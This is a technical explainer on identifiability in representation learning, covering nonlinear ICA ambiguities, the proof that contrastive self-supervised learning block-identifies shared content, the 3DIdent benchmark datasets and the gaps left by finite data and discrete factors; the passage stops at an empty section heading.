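# Identifiability theory and practice in representation learning: continuous latents, finite datasets and asymptotic guarantees

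## What it means for a representation to be identifiable

Representation learning uses a neural network called an encoder to turn raw data, such as the pixels of a photograph, into a shorter list of numbers that other programs can work with. This list is the representation. Engineers usually train the encoder on unlabelled data and check that the representation helps with some later task, but they don't specify what each number should stand for.

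Identifiability theory is the mathematical study of when a learned representation is guaranteed to contain the hidden factors that generated the data. Most of its theorems have the same form: if the hidden factors are of a certain kind, and an encoder reaches the best possible value of a certain training objective, then the representation contains those factors, up to a stated ambiguity. The subject is older than deep learning. Statisticians met the problem decades ago in factor analysis, and it came into machine learning largely through independent component analysis (ICA), a family of methods for recovering the original signals from mixtures of them.

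### A scene and its hidden factors

Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain the idea by imagining that a virtual renderer made every image in a collection. Suppose the scene is a teapot on coloured ground under a coloured spotlight. To draw it, the renderer needs the teapot's position and orientation, the place of the light, and the hues of teapot, ground and light. These hidden inputs are the latent factors. Collect them in a vector $z$, write $f$ for the renderer, and the image is

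$$x = f(z).$$

The function $f$ is the mixing function, because every pixel depends on many factors at once. The encoder $g$ works in the other direction and computes $\hat z = g(x)$. Since $x = f(z)$, the learned numbers are $\hat z = g(f(z))$, and the whole theory concerns the composite map $h = g \circ f$, which leads from the true factors to the learned ones. (Letters vary in this literature; some authors write $g$ for the renderer and $f$ for the encoder.)

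Nearly all the theorems require $f$ to be invertible, meaning that two different scenes never produce the same image. A plain ball would violate this requirement, since rotating it does not change the image. In *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021) chose a teapot for their test images because it has no rotational symmetry. They also gave the object, the light and the ground different colour saturations so that the teapot would always stand out from the ground.

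### The definition, and the ambiguities it leaves

The formal definition comes from statistics. A model is a family of probability distributions $P_\theta$, one for each value of a parameter $\theta$. The model is identifiable if $P_{\theta_1} = P_{\theta_2}$ implies $\theta_1 = \theta_2$, so that different parameter values always give different distributions.

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, illustrate this with a coin. If the only parameter is the probability of heads, the model is identifiable, because endless tossing reveals that probability. If a computer instead draws a hidden number from a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and prints "heads" whenever the number is positive, the chance of heads depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation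 of 1 gives heads 84% of the time, and so does a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 2, so no number of outputs can distinguish them.

In representation learning, the parameter consists of the mixing function $f$ and the distribution $p_z$ of the latent factors. A set of images cannot determine this pair exactly, because nothing in the images shows whether a teapot's height is coordinate three or coordinate seven, or whether it is measured in centimetres. Theorists therefore choose in advance which differences to allow, and call the model identifiable up to those differences if any two parameter pairs that generate the same data differ only in those ways. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (Komanduri, Wu and colleagues, 2023) sets out the usual choices.

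| Ambiguity | Relation of learned to true factors | In the teapot scene |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation and coordinate-wise change | $\hat z_i = h_i(z_{\sigma(i)})$, each $h_i$ invertible, $\sigma$ a reordering | One coordinate holds the light's hue and nothing else, perhaps on a stretched scale |
| Linear (affine) map | $\hat z = Az + b$, $A$ invertible | Each coordinate may blend position, angle and hue in fixed proportions |
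| Block | $\hat c = h(c)$, $h$ invertible, $c$ a group of factors | The position coordinates come out together, scrambled among themselves but free of hue |

A representation that satisfies the first row is disentangled, meaning that each coordinate corresponds to one latent factor. Recovery in the sense of the last row is called block-identifiability. Colour illustrates why recovering a block may be the best one can hope for. As Reizinger and colleagues point out, red-green-blue values and hue-saturation-value coordinates describe the same colours and yield identical images. Converting between them mixes all three numbers, so there is no reason to treat either system as the "true" one.

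The choice of ambiguity matters in practice. In one of their 2021 experiments on teapot images, Zimmermann and colleagues trained an encoder whose outputs could take any value. A linear regression between the representation and the true factors reached an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of 97.7%, but the average correlation between single coordinates and their best-matching factors was only 56%. When they restricted the outputs to a box, that correlation rose to 99% and the $R^2$ hardly changed. Either encoder would be good enough for predicting the teapot's position by regression, but someone who wants to read the position off one coordinate, or change it without changing the other factors, needs the second.

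### Why independent samples are not enough

Much of this theory is "nonparametric", meaning that it does not assume a fixed formula with a short list of coefficients for either the mixing function $f$ or the distribution of the latents. The term refers to these assumptions, so it applies even when the model is a neural network with many parameters. The mixing function may be any smooth invertible function, and the latent distribution may be any member of a broad class, such as all smooth densities. This generality is attractive because nobody has a formula for how the world produces photographs.

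Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that if nothing limits the mixing function, infinitely many solutions always exist, even when the latent factors are assumed to be independent of each other. Each solution is a different set of independent factors with its own mixing function, and all of them account for the data equally well. The result applies to observations that are independent samples, with no time order or labels.

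Two variables suffice to see it. Let $z_1$ be the teapot's horizontal position and $z_2$ the hue of the light, both independent standard Gaussians. Their joint density is

$$p(z_1, z_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(z_1^2 + z_2^2)\right),$$

which depends only on the distance from the origin. Now rotate the pair by an angle $\alpha$:

$$z_1' = z_1\cos\alpha - z_2\sin\alpha, \qquad z_2' = z_1\sin\alpha + z_2\cos\alpha.$$

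Rotation preserves distance from the origin, so $z_1'$ and $z_2'$ are again independent standard Gaussians. A new mixing function $f'$ that first undoes the rotation and then applies $f$ produces exactly the same images with the same probabilities. Under a 45-degree rotation, the latents $(1, 0)$, which describe a teapot one unit to the right under average light, become $(0.71, 0.71)$, and each new latent mixes position and hue. An encoder that has learned the rotated latents therefore fits the images exactly as well as one that has learned the original ones.

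When the mixing is linear, Gaussian factors are the obstacle to identifiability. Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof that non-Gaussian independent factors are identifiable up to order and scale when $f$ is a matrix. Intuitively, a sum of independent variables looks more Gaussian than the variables themselves, so one can find the factors by searching for the least Gaussian combinations of the observed variables.

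This solution no longer works for a general nonlinear $f$. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) describes a map that causes the same problem for latents with any smooth distribution. The map transforms each latent into a standard Gaussian, rotates the result, and transforms each coordinate back to the original distribution. For two independent latents that are uniform between 0 and 1, the point $(0.84, 0.50)$ becomes $(1, 0)$ after the first step, $(0.71, 0.71)$ after a 45-degree rotation, and $(0.76, 0.76)$ after the last step. The new latents are still uniform and independent, but each is a blend of the original two. Since the mixing function can be anything, another one can undo this map and produce the same observations from the new latents.

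An older construction, which the mathematician Georges Darmois published in the early 1950s, is more damaging still. Given any two observed variables, define

$$u(\xi_1, \xi_2) = P(x_2 < \xi_2 \mid x_1 = \xi_1),$$

the rank of the second variable among all cases that share the same value of the first. This rank is uniform whatever the first variable happens to be, and so it is independent of it. Hence $x_1$ itself, raw and unprocessed, qualifies as an "independent component" with $u$ as its partner. So does nearly any smooth function of $x_1$ and $x_2$ that one cares to start from. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) rightly calls this outcome absurd.

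If the true factors and a scrambled version fit the data equally well, a good fit is no reason to believe in either. The result does not rule out that an encoder trained on independent samples will find the true factors, since a particular architecture might happen to favour them. Hyvärinen and colleagues add that popular generative networks, such as variational autoencoders and generative adversarial networks, usually start from Gaussian latents, so the plain rotation problem returns in addition to the nonlinear one.

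### What restores identifiability

One remedy is to restrict the mixing function $f$. The conference version of Hyvärinen and Pajunen's work, *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998), showed that the solution for two latents is unique up to a rotation when $f$ is conformal, meaning that it preserves angles. Renderers do not preserve angles, and most later work has left $f$ general and required richer data.

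The extra data may be an auxiliary variable, such as a time stamp, a class label, or a note of which environment an image came from. The latents must be independent within each value of the variable, and their distributions must change from one value to the next. In the rotation example, suppose that the teapot's position varies more widely in a second, labelled batch of images, with variance 4 instead of 1, while the hue keeps variance 1. After the 45-degree rotation, the two false latents have covariance $(4-1)/2 = 1.5$ in that batch, so they are no longer independent, which rules out the rotated solution. Each further batch adds similar constraints, and under technical conditions on how much the distributions vary, only harmless ambiguities remain.

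Paired views can also help make a representation identifiable. Each observation comes with a second one of the same underlying thing, such as a photograph from another camera, a caption or an altered copy. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) takes its title from the stele that carries one decree in three versions. Similarly, several views together can determine what one leaves ambiguous. The views must share something but otherwise differ enough, because an identical copy adds no information.

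Finally, interventions are deliberate changes to one factor or to the mechanism that produces it. They help identify only the factors they affect. *Causal Component Analysis* (2023) gives a counterexample in which a family of datasets is available, but two of the latents are Gaussian with equal variance in all of them. Rotating those two latents leaves every dataset unchanged.

### Content, style and the contrastive loss

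Paired views matter most for current practice because self-supervised learning, the dominant way of training encoders without labels, relies on them. Practitioners usually make altered copies of an image by cropping or recolouring it, then train the encoder to give the copies similar representations.

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, turned this recipe into a latent variable model. They split the latents into two groups, $z = (c, s)$. Content, $c$, is whatever the two views share exactly. Style, $s$, is whatever may differ. The two views are then

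$$x = f(c, s), \qquad \tilde x = f(c, \tilde s).$$

Whether a factor counts as content or style depends on how the pairs of views are generated, not on how important the factor is to a human viewer. The teapot's position is content if the two views differ only in hue, but style if they differ in position. The latents need not be independent, as content may influence style, though style may not influence content.

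To recover content, an encoder should produce the same output for both views. The alignment term measures how far it falls short, as the average of $\|g(x) - g(\tilde x)\|^2$ over pairs. By itself this term has a useless solution, since an encoder that maps every image to one point aligns everything perfectly. The entropy term $H(g(x))$ prevents the collapse by measuring how widely the representations spread. Together they form the objective

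$$\mathcal{L}(g) = \mathbb{E}\left[\|g(x) - g(\tilde x)\|^2\right] - H(g(x)),$$

where the outputs of $g$ lie between 0 and 1 in each coordinate. Entropy on that cube is greatest, at zero, when the outputs are uniform, and it falls to minus infinity if they all pile up at a point. The ideal encoder therefore aligns every pair and fills the cube evenly.

Entropy is hard to compute directly, so practitioners minimise a contrastive loss instead. The best known is InfoNCE. For a batch of $K$ pairs $(x_i, \tilde x_i)$,

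$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}}(g) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log \frac{\exp\{\mathrm{sim}(g(x_i), g(\tilde x_i))/\tau\}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp\{\mathrm{sim}(g(x_i), g(\tilde x_j))/\tau\}}\right].$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is a similarity score, such as the negative squared distance, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in score affect the fraction. The fraction is the probability of picking the right partner for $x_i$ out of $K$ candidates. Alignment pulls true partners together, which raises the numerator, while spread pushes other images away, which lowers the rest of the denominator. A collapsed encoder can do no better than chance, $1/K$. Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023) note in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* that with squared distance and a temperature of 1, the loss behaves like alignment plus entropy as $K$ grows without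 limit.

What the best encoder recovers depends on how the two views in each pair differ. Zimmermann and colleagues let every factor change slightly between views and proved that, if the latents are uniformly distributed on a sphere, the encoder recovers all of them up to a rotation. Von Kügelgen and colleagues kept some factors, called the content, exactly fixed between views and proved, under several further assumptions, that the content is block-identifiable.

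### A property of the distribution, and a procedure on a dataset

Identifiability is a property of the model, and it does not guarantee a good estimate. The coin's probability of heads is identifiable, but after 1,000 tosses and 600 heads, the estimate still has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Nor can good estimation make up for a lack of identifiability. For the computer with the hidden Gaussian, more tosses improve the estimate of $\mu/\sigma$ but cannot determine $\mu$.

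For encoders, the theory differs from practice in two ways. First, the theorems concern the population objective, the loss averaged over the true data distribution, which only infinite data would reveal, whereas actual training minimises an average over a finite set of images. Second, the theorems concern a global minimum, but an optimiser may stop elsewhere. Daunhawer and colleagues state that their proof uses the limiting objective while their experiments use InfoNCE on finite batches. Reizinger and colleagues count infinite data and fully converged training among the strong assumptions that most of this theory makes.

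Komanduri and colleagues note that identifiability is strictly a property of infinite data, but they also write that in practice it essentially guarantees the same solution, up to tolerable ambiguities, however often one retrains. This is true if every run reaches the optimum of the population objective, but real runs do not. Even perfect agreement between runs would not by itself mean that they agree with the true factors.

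### The teapot and its successors

Natural photographs don't come with a list of their true factors, so nobody can check directly whether an encoder has recovered them. Researchers use rendered images instead, and three related datasets appear throughout this literature.

Zimmermann and colleagues made the original, 3DIdent, in 2021. It contains 250,000 training images and 25,000 test images of the teapot, at 224 by 224 pixels, with shadows and coloured light. Ten continuous numbers describe each scene: three for the teapot's position, three for its rotation, one for the spotlight's position, and three for the hues of the object, ground and light. The renderer samples all ten independently and uniformly. Several earlier benchmarks took their factors from a coarse grid, which makes them a poor match for theorems that assume continuous latents.

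Causal3DIdent, from von Kügelgen and colleagues, adds six shapes to the teapot (a hare, a dragon, a cow, an armadillo, a horse and a head), so each scene has one of seven object shapes plus the ten continuous factors. The shape, the spotlight's position and the hues of the light and background still vary independently, but the object's position, rotation and hue now depend on other factors. Hares, for instance, tend to match the colours of their surroundings, like animals with seasonal camouflage.

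In Multimodal3DIdent, Daunhawer and colleagues pair each image with a caption. The content, which image and caption always share, is the object's shape and its position, given as one of three values along each axis, such as left, centre or right. The object's colour is style. The image shows a continuous hue, while the caption uses the nearest colour name from a palette chosen at random from three, so the same hue can have different names in different captions. Rotation, spotlight position and background colour appear only in the image, and the choice among five types of phrasing appears only in the text.

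## How a typical guarantee is proved, and what it assumes

Von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) prove that three kinds of model recover content. Theorem 4.2 covers a generative model fitted to pairs of images, which scales poorly to complex images. Theorem 4.3 covers an encoder that is invertible by design, as few popular networks are. Theorem 4.4 covers an ordinary encoder that minimises alignment minus entropy. This last setting is closest to current practice, and the proof is short enough to follow step by step.

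### The statement

The latents $z = (c, s)$ consist of $n_c$ content coordinates and $n_s$ style coordinates. They range over an open region that is in one piece and has no holes, and any possible content can occur with any possible style. The other conditions are these:

- The mixing function $f$ is smooth and invertible, and its inverse is smooth too.
- The latents have a smooth probability density $p_z$, which is positive almost everywhere in the region.
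- The two views share their content exactly. In symbols, $p(\tilde z \mid z) = \delta(\tilde c - c)\,p(\tilde s \mid s)$, where the delta function puts all the probability on $\tilde c = c$.
- In each pair, a random subset of the style coordinates changes and the rest stay as they were. Every style coordinate belongs to at least one subset that has a positive probability of changing. The new values of that subset have a smooth density, which is positive in some neighbourhood of the old values.

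(The theorem as printed refers to conditions (i) to (iv), but the paper lists only three, because it states the equality of content separately.)

The loss for an encoder $g$ is alignment minus entropy, $\mathcal{L}(g) = \mathbb{E}[\|g(x) - g(\tilde x)\|^2] - H(g(x))$. Any smooth encoder with $n_c$ outputs, each between 0 and 1, that minimises this loss satisfies $g(x) = h(c)$ for some invertible function $h$. This means that $g$ block-identifies the content.

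A style factor need not change in every pair, nor ever change alone.

### A content-only encoder reaches the minimum

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ cannot fall below zero, because a squared distance is never negative and the entropy of a distribution on the unit cube is at most zero. Von Kügelgen and colleagues begin by showing that some encoder achieves zero loss.

Their encoder undoes the renderer, keeps the content coordinates and reshapes them until they fill the cube evenly. For the reshaping they use the Darmois construction, the same device that produces absurd "independent components" when one applies it to raw observations. It does no harm here because it acts on content alone:

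$$d_i(c) = P(C_i < c_i \mid c_1, \dots, c_{i-1}).$$

The map $d$ replaces each coordinate with its rank, as a fraction between 0 and 1, among all cases that agree on the earlier coordinates. For example, suppose that $c_1$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and $c_2$ is uniform between 0 and $c_1$. Then $d(c) = (c_1, c_2/c_1)$, so the content $(0.8, 0.2)$ becomes $(0.8, 0.25)$. The two new coordinates are uniform and independent.

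The resulting encoder gives both views the same output, because their content is the same, and its output is uniform, so both terms of the loss are zero. Building this encoder would require knowing $f$, but the proof only requires that it exists. Neither the alignment term nor the negative entropy can fall below zero, so the minimum loss is zero and both terms must be zero for every minimiser. Every minimiser therefore gives the two views of a pair the same output with probability one, and its outputs are uniform on the cube.

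### Why style cannot enter

Let $h = g \circ f$ be the map from the true latents to the learned numbers, and suppose that $h$ depends on some style factor, such as the hue of the light. Then the derivative of $h$ with respect to hue is nonzero at some scene $(c^*, s^*)$. Because $h$ is smooth, this derivative is continuous, so at least one output strictly increases or strictly decreases with hue in a small interval around that scene's hue. Two views of the scene that differ only in hue, one just above the original value and one just below it, therefore get different outputs from the encoder.

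A single pair like this would not matter, because it has probability zero and adds nothing to an average. But the difference

$$\psi(c, s, \tilde s) = |h(c, s) - h(c, \tilde s)|$$

is a continuous function, so it stays positive when the content and the two styles move a little. There is a whole open set of pairs on which the outputs disagree. The density of the latents is positive, so the first view falls in the right place with positive probability, and the condition on style changes gives the second view a positive probability of landing on the other side of the original hue. The encoder therefore treats the two views differently with positive probability. This contradicts the finding that a minimiser gives them the same output, so $h$ cannot depend on the hue, or on any other style factor.

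This argument works only if the region of possible styles is connected. If the region consisted of two separate parts, and the second view's style was always in the same part as the first's, an encoder could encode which part the style was in without reducing alignment.

### Why no content is lost

An encoder that ignores style could still discard part of the content, but not if its output is uniform. With a single content factor, the density of the output at a value $y$ is the sum of $p(c)/|h'(c)|$ over all contents $c$ that $h$ maps to $y$. If a smooth $h$ changed direction, its derivative would be zero at that point and the output density there would be infinite. A uniform density equals 1 everywhere, so $h$ never changes direction, and no two contents share an output.

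When there are several content factors, von Kügelgen and colleagues use a proposition from Zimmermann and colleagues (2021). Under mild conditions on the two spaces, a differentiable map that carries one positive, finite density to another is a bijection, meaning it pairs inputs and outputs one to one.

The smoothness of the encoder matters here because an encoder with kinks can reach zero loss while mapping different contents to the same output. Suppose a single content factor is uniform between 0 and 1, and $h(c) = c$ except between 0.4 and 0.6. There, $h$ climbs from 0.4 to 0.6, falls back to 0.4 and climbs to 0.6 again, always with a slope of 3 or −3. Three branches cover the outputs between 0.4 and 0.6, and each supplies a third of the density, so the output is still uniform and the loss is zero. But the contents 0.433, 0.5 and 0.567 all produce the output 0.5.

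Theorem 4.4 excludes this zigzag only because it has corners. Networks with piecewise-linear activation functions, such as the leaky ReLU in von Kügelgen and colleagues' image encoder, can have such corners. Rounding off the corners makes the map smooth and can raise the loss by an arbitrarily small amount. Training may never produce a zigzag like this, but a loss very near the minimum does not rule it out.

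### A worked example

Let content $c$ and style $s$ be independent numbers, each uniform between 0 and 1. The second view keeps $c$ and draws a new style $\tilde s$. Five possible encoders, each with one output, have the following losses.

| Output of the encoder | Alignment | Entropy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $s$ | 1/6 | 0 | 0.167 |
| $c + s$, reshaped to be uniform | 0.085 | 0 | 0.085 |
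| $c/2$ | 0 | −0.693 | 0.693 |
| A constant | 0 | $-\infty$ | $\infty$ |

An encoder that outputs style fills the interval as evenly as one that outputs content, so the entropy is the same. But style is drawn independently in the two views, so the alignment loss is the expected squared difference between two independent uniform numbers, which is the sum of their variances, $1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6$. For any uniform output in this example, the alignment loss is $1/6$ times the share of the output's variance that content does not explain. Content explains 49% of the variance of the reshaped sum, so the sum's alignment loss is 0.085.

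The output $c/2$ contains all of the content and nothing else, but its loss is four times that of an encoder that has learned only style. The guarantee applies only at the minimum loss, so if two encoders both fail to reach that minimum, the one with the lower loss can easily be worse at isolating the content.

The increase in loss from encoding style also depends on how much style changes between views. If the second view shifted $s$ by a random amount between −0.1 and 0.1 instead of drawing a new value, encoding style would add only about 0.003 to the loss. The minimum would still exclude style, but removing style during training would lower the loss much less.

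### Many partial views

The setups so far have two views, both produced by the same renderer. Daunhawer and colleagues allow a different mixing function for each of two modalities, such as images and text, and add latents that affect only one modality. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, extend the result to any number of views, each of which may depend on only some of the latents. In their example, a patient's X-ray shows a broken bone, an MRI scan shows what the fracture did to nearby tissue, and a blood sample reveals an infection.

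View $k$ is $x_k = f_k(z_{S_k})$, where $S_k$ lists the latents it depends on. The content of a set of views is the intersection of their lists. The paper's running example has six latents and four views, and each view depends on all but one latent. The first view lacks $z_6$, the second $z_4$, the third $z_5$ and the fourth $z_3$. The first two views share $z_1, z_2, z_3$ and $z_5$, while all four share only $z_1$ and $z_2$. Whether a latent is content or style therefore depends on which views are compared.

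Each view has its own encoder $g_k$, with as many outputs as there are shared latents, and together the encoders minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k<k'} \mathbb{E}\left[\|g_k(x_k) - g_{k'}(x_{k'})\|\right] - \sum_k H(g_k(x_k)).$$

Yao and colleagues prove that every encoder then block-identifies the shared content. They describe their proof as following the 2021 steps "with slight adaptation". They again use the Darmois construction to show that the loss can reach zero. From this they deduce that the outputs must agree across views and be uniformly distributed, and they finish with the same proposition about bijections.

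The adapted part is the argument about style. Suppose that the encoder for the first view depends on $z_3$, which is not content for the full set because the fourth view does not depend on it. If $z_3$ varies slightly while all other latents stay fixed, the output for the first view moves steadily in one direction and the output for the fourth does not change, so the two can agree at no more than one value of $z_3$. Since the latents have a positive density, the views disagree with positive probability, which contradicts the agreement required at the minimum. The argument does not need deliberate perturbations of style, because the views already depend on different latents.

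Several overlapping views can also separate latents that two views leave in one block. The first and third views share $z_1, z_2, z_3$ and $z_4$. Once encoders have recovered this block and the one that the first and second views share, one can apply the theorem again, treating the two learned representations as a new pair of views, to recover the blocks' intersection, $z_1, z_2$ and $z_3$. Given enough suitable overlaps, repeated intersections could isolate single latents. Yao and colleagues prove similar rules for differences and unions of blocks, but those require the parts to be independent of each other.

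### From the theorem to trust in an encoder

Anyone who trusts a particular encoder because of Theorem 4.4 relies on six premises, in addition to assuming that the renderer is smooth and invertible and that the encoder is smooth.

1. The latents are continuous, with a smooth and positive density. Smoothness makes the Darmois map smooth, so that a content-only encoder can reach the minimum. Positivity turns an open set of disagreeing pairs into a positive probability of disagreement, and the proposition about bijections needs a positive density as well. Object shape is not continuous, although it is a factor in Causal3DIdent.

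2. Content is exactly equal in both views. Otherwise the content-only encoder would not align perfectly. The minimum could then lie above zero, and it would no longer follow that every minimiser gives the two views the same output. Pairs that researchers retrieve from a finite collection of images often match only roughly.

3. Every style factor varies freely between views. The argument that style cannot enter depends on this. It is not enough that each factor changes. If two hues always shifted by the same amount, their difference would never change, and an encoder could record that difference at no cost in alignment.

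4. Training minimises the population objective. The proof moves from an average of zero to agreement with probability one, and this step is valid only for an average over the true distribution. Perfect alignment on a finite set of pairs constrains the encoder on those pairs and leaves it free elsewhere. The entropy, too, is that of the true output distribution, which InfoNCE estimates from a finite number of unpaired images.

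5. The optimiser reaches the global minimum. Both the exclusion of style and the preservation of content start from a loss of exactly zero.

6. The encoder has as many outputs as there are content factors. With too many outputs, content alone could not fill the cube, so the content-only encoder would not reach the minimum. With too few, the map from content to outputs could not be a smooth bijection.

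If all of these assumptions hold, the representation contains all of the content and nothing else, though possibly in a distorted form. If any of them fails, the encoder may still have recovered the content, but the theorem no longer gives us a reason to think so.

In an appendix, Yao and colleagues acknowledge discrete latents, imperfectly matched pairs and finite data among the gaps between theory and practice. They conclude that finite samples make "converging to global minimum almost impossible in practice". Taken literally, this means that the theorem almost never applies to a trained encoder. It can still explain what training tends towards, but we need experiments to find out how close training comes.

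### A simulation built to satisfy the conditions

Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data before testing it on images. They drew five content and five style factors from Gaussian distributions and mixed them with a randomly chosen, invertible three-layer network. To make the second view, they added Gaussian noise to each style factor with a set probability. They then trained an encoder with five outputs using the InfoNCE loss, and used a flexible nonlinear regression to predict the true factors from those outputs. The scores below are averages over three training runs.

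| Data | Content $R^2$ | Style $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| All style factors change, no dependence | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Each style factor changes with probability 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| As above, with correlations within content and within style | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| As above, with content also influencing style | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The data satisfied the premises about latents, pairs and style changes, and the number of outputs was correct. Training used finite batches and an ordinary optimiser, so it only approximated the population objective and its global minimum. The scores therefore suggest that, with ten latents and a small network, these two approximations have little effect on how well content is recovered. Even a linear regression predicted content with an $R^2$ of at least 0.97, although the theorem permits any invertible distortion.

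Theorem 4.4 also implies that the representation contains only content, but the results support this less clearly. The style score of 0.80 is consistent with the theorem, because content that influences style also helps to predict it. The score of 0.37 comes from data in which content and style are independent, so a representation of content alone would have scored zero. Training must therefore not have reached an exact minimiser. Daunhawer and colleagues later repeated the simulation and found the same pattern, with content scores of 0.99 to 1.00 and a style score of 0.52 when content and style were independent.

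Von Kügelgen and colleagues attribute the leak to the number of encoder outputs. When the content factors are correlated, they write, fewer than five dimensions hold nearly all of the information, and the encoder fills the spare capacity with style. They report that three outputs already bring the content score close to 1 for the correlated data. The theorem assumes a known content dimension, which is five here however strong the correlations are, but a training run behaves as if it were smaller.

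### When nobody knows the content dimension

Outside simulations, the number of content factors is usually unknown. If the encoder has too few outputs, the objective does not determine which part of the content the encoder keeps. For example, if the content is the teapot's horizontal and vertical positions, an encoder with one output can encode either position or any blend of the two. The loss is zero for any of these, as long as the output is uniform. In the 2021 simulation with five independent content factors, an encoder with one output reached a content score of about 0.2.

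Too many outputs cause the opposite problem. Return to the example with one content and one style factor, and give the encoder two outputs. A smooth function of content alone now traces a curve in the unit square, and the entropy of a distribution on a curve is minus infinity. The encoder has to use style to escape this penalty. It could try to use only a little, by squeezing style into an interval of width $w$ in the second output. The loss would then be

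$$\frac{w^2}{6} - \ln w,$$

which keeps falling until $w$ reaches 1. Within this family, the best encoder reports style in full and accepts the alignment cost of $1/6$. The entropy term, which protects content when the dimension is right, pulls style in when the dimension is too large.

Extra outputs are less of a problem with InfoNCE. With squared distance as the similarity measure and very large batches, an extra output that encodes only unshared noise never lowers the loss, because it worsens the alignment term at least as much as it improves the term that rewards spreading the representations. Encoding a style factor that the views partly share can still lower the loss.

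This fits the results of Daunhawer and colleagues, who varied the number of encoder outputs on the image-caption pairs of Multimodal3DIdent. The encoders captured shape and position well once they had three or four outputs. With more capacity they also captured the object's colour, which image and caption share imperfectly, so the representation mixed factors the views share exactly with one they share only roughly. At every size, the encoders mostly ignored rotation, spotlight position and background colour, since the captions contain nothing about them.

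Yao and colleagues' second theorem does not assume a known content size. Each view's encoder has one output for every latent behind that view, and for each set of views a learned mask selects the outputs that the set has in common. The theorem concerns the solution whose masks select the most outputs among all those that minimise the loss. A mask that selected too many would include something the views do not share, and the selected outputs would then differ between views. The largest mask that still minimises the loss therefore has the right size. Yao and colleagues apply the entropy term to a transformed copy of the outputs, because uniform outputs are independent and the true latents may not be.

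This removes one unknown number but still requires knowing the total number of latents behind each view. Yao and colleagues also describe the search for the best masks as highly non-convex. In their main experiment with images and captions, they gave the method the true content indices, and elsewhere they treated the content sizes as settings to tune. Von Kügelgen and colleagues did not know the content dimension in their image experiments, because it depended on how they altered the images. They used eight outputs throughout and report that the choice mostly made little difference.

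## Discrete factors such as object shape

Causal3DIdent and Multimodal3DIdent violate the theorem's first premise, that every latent is continuous, because they include discrete object shapes, such as a hare or a cow. In Multimodal3DIdent, every content factor is categorical, and shape and position together have only 63 possible combinations.

It matters whether the discrete factor is style or content. If only style is discrete, the proof barely changes. Suppose content is continuous and the encoder's output depends on which of two phrasings a caption uses. The outputs for the two phrasings then differ over a whole range of contents, so views with different phrasings get different outputs with positive probability. As before, this cannot happen at the minimum. The argument requires only that style can switch between any two of its values, either directly or through other values.

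If content is discrete, the proof fails at its first step.

### Why a content-only encoder no longer has the lowest loss

The first step needs a content-only encoder with zero loss. If the only content is a shape with $k$ possible values, such an encoder has just $k$ possible outputs. The loss includes a differential entropy term, $-\int p \ln p$, which requires a density, and a distribution over $k$ isolated points doesn't have one.

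If we blur each point into a short interval of width $w$ and the classes are equally common, the outputs are uniform over a total length of $kw$, and their entropy is $\ln(kw)$. With three classes, the entropy is −3.5 for a width of 0.01 and −8.1 for a width of 0.0001. It falls to minus infinity as the intervals shrink to points. An encoder that identifies the shape perfectly and ignores everything else therefore has an infinite loss, as a collapsed encoder does.

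The Darmois construction fails here because it maps each of the seven shapes to a single number, and seven numbers cannot cover an interval. The last step of the proof also fails, because there is no one-to-one map between seven points and a cube. To reach a finite loss, the encoder must also use style, the only information in the image besides content.

### A class spread over an interval

Suppose that the shape $c$ takes the values $0, 1, \dots, k-1$ with equal probability, and that one style factor $s$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The second view keeps $c$ and draws a new style. Now give each class its own interval of width $1/k$, and let style determine the place within it:

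$$g = \frac{c + s}{k}.$$

The outputs fill the unit interval evenly, so the entropy is zero, the highest possible value. The two views of a pair land in the same interval but at different places, and the alignment cost is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{s - \tilde s}{k}\right)^2\right] = \frac{1}{6k^2}.$$

| Number of classes | Alignment cost | Share of output variance due to style |
|---|---|---|
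| 3 | 0.019 | 11% |
| 7 | 0.0034 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.0017 | 1% |

Using less style would raise the loss. With three classes, halving the width of each interval would lower the alignment term by 0.014 but raise the entropy term by 0.69. The exact minimum is slightly below $1/(6k^2)$, because moving the outputs slightly towards the middle of each interval lowers the alignment term more than it raises the entropy term. For three classes, the minimum is only about 0.0001 below this value.

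This encoder preserves the shape, since the intervals do not overlap. It also preserves all of the style, since multiplying the exact output by $k$ and removing the whole number gives $s$. However, the style signal shrinks as the number of classes grows. If a later program reads the output with a typical error of 0.05, it can still estimate style roughly when there are three classes, but with ten classes the error is half the width of an interval.

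The result also depends on the probe (the model that predicts a factor from the representation). A linear regression of style on this output has an $R^2$ of $1/k^2$, which is 0.11 for three classes and 0.01 for ten. A flexible regression could reach 1, but it would have to learn a sawtooth curve with $k$ teeth. A representation of many classes may therefore get a low style score even if it contains the style, because the style is hard to extract.

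The example concerns the theorem's idealised objective, whereas InfoNCE compares a finite number of images and so places only a finite penalty on outputs that coincide. As with noise in surplus outputs, encoding a freshly drawn style doesn't lower the InfoNCE loss when the similarity measure is squared distance. Encoding a partly shared style factor can lower it, because the factor helps to pick out the right partner when several images in a batch show the same shape.

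### Shape combined with a continuous factor

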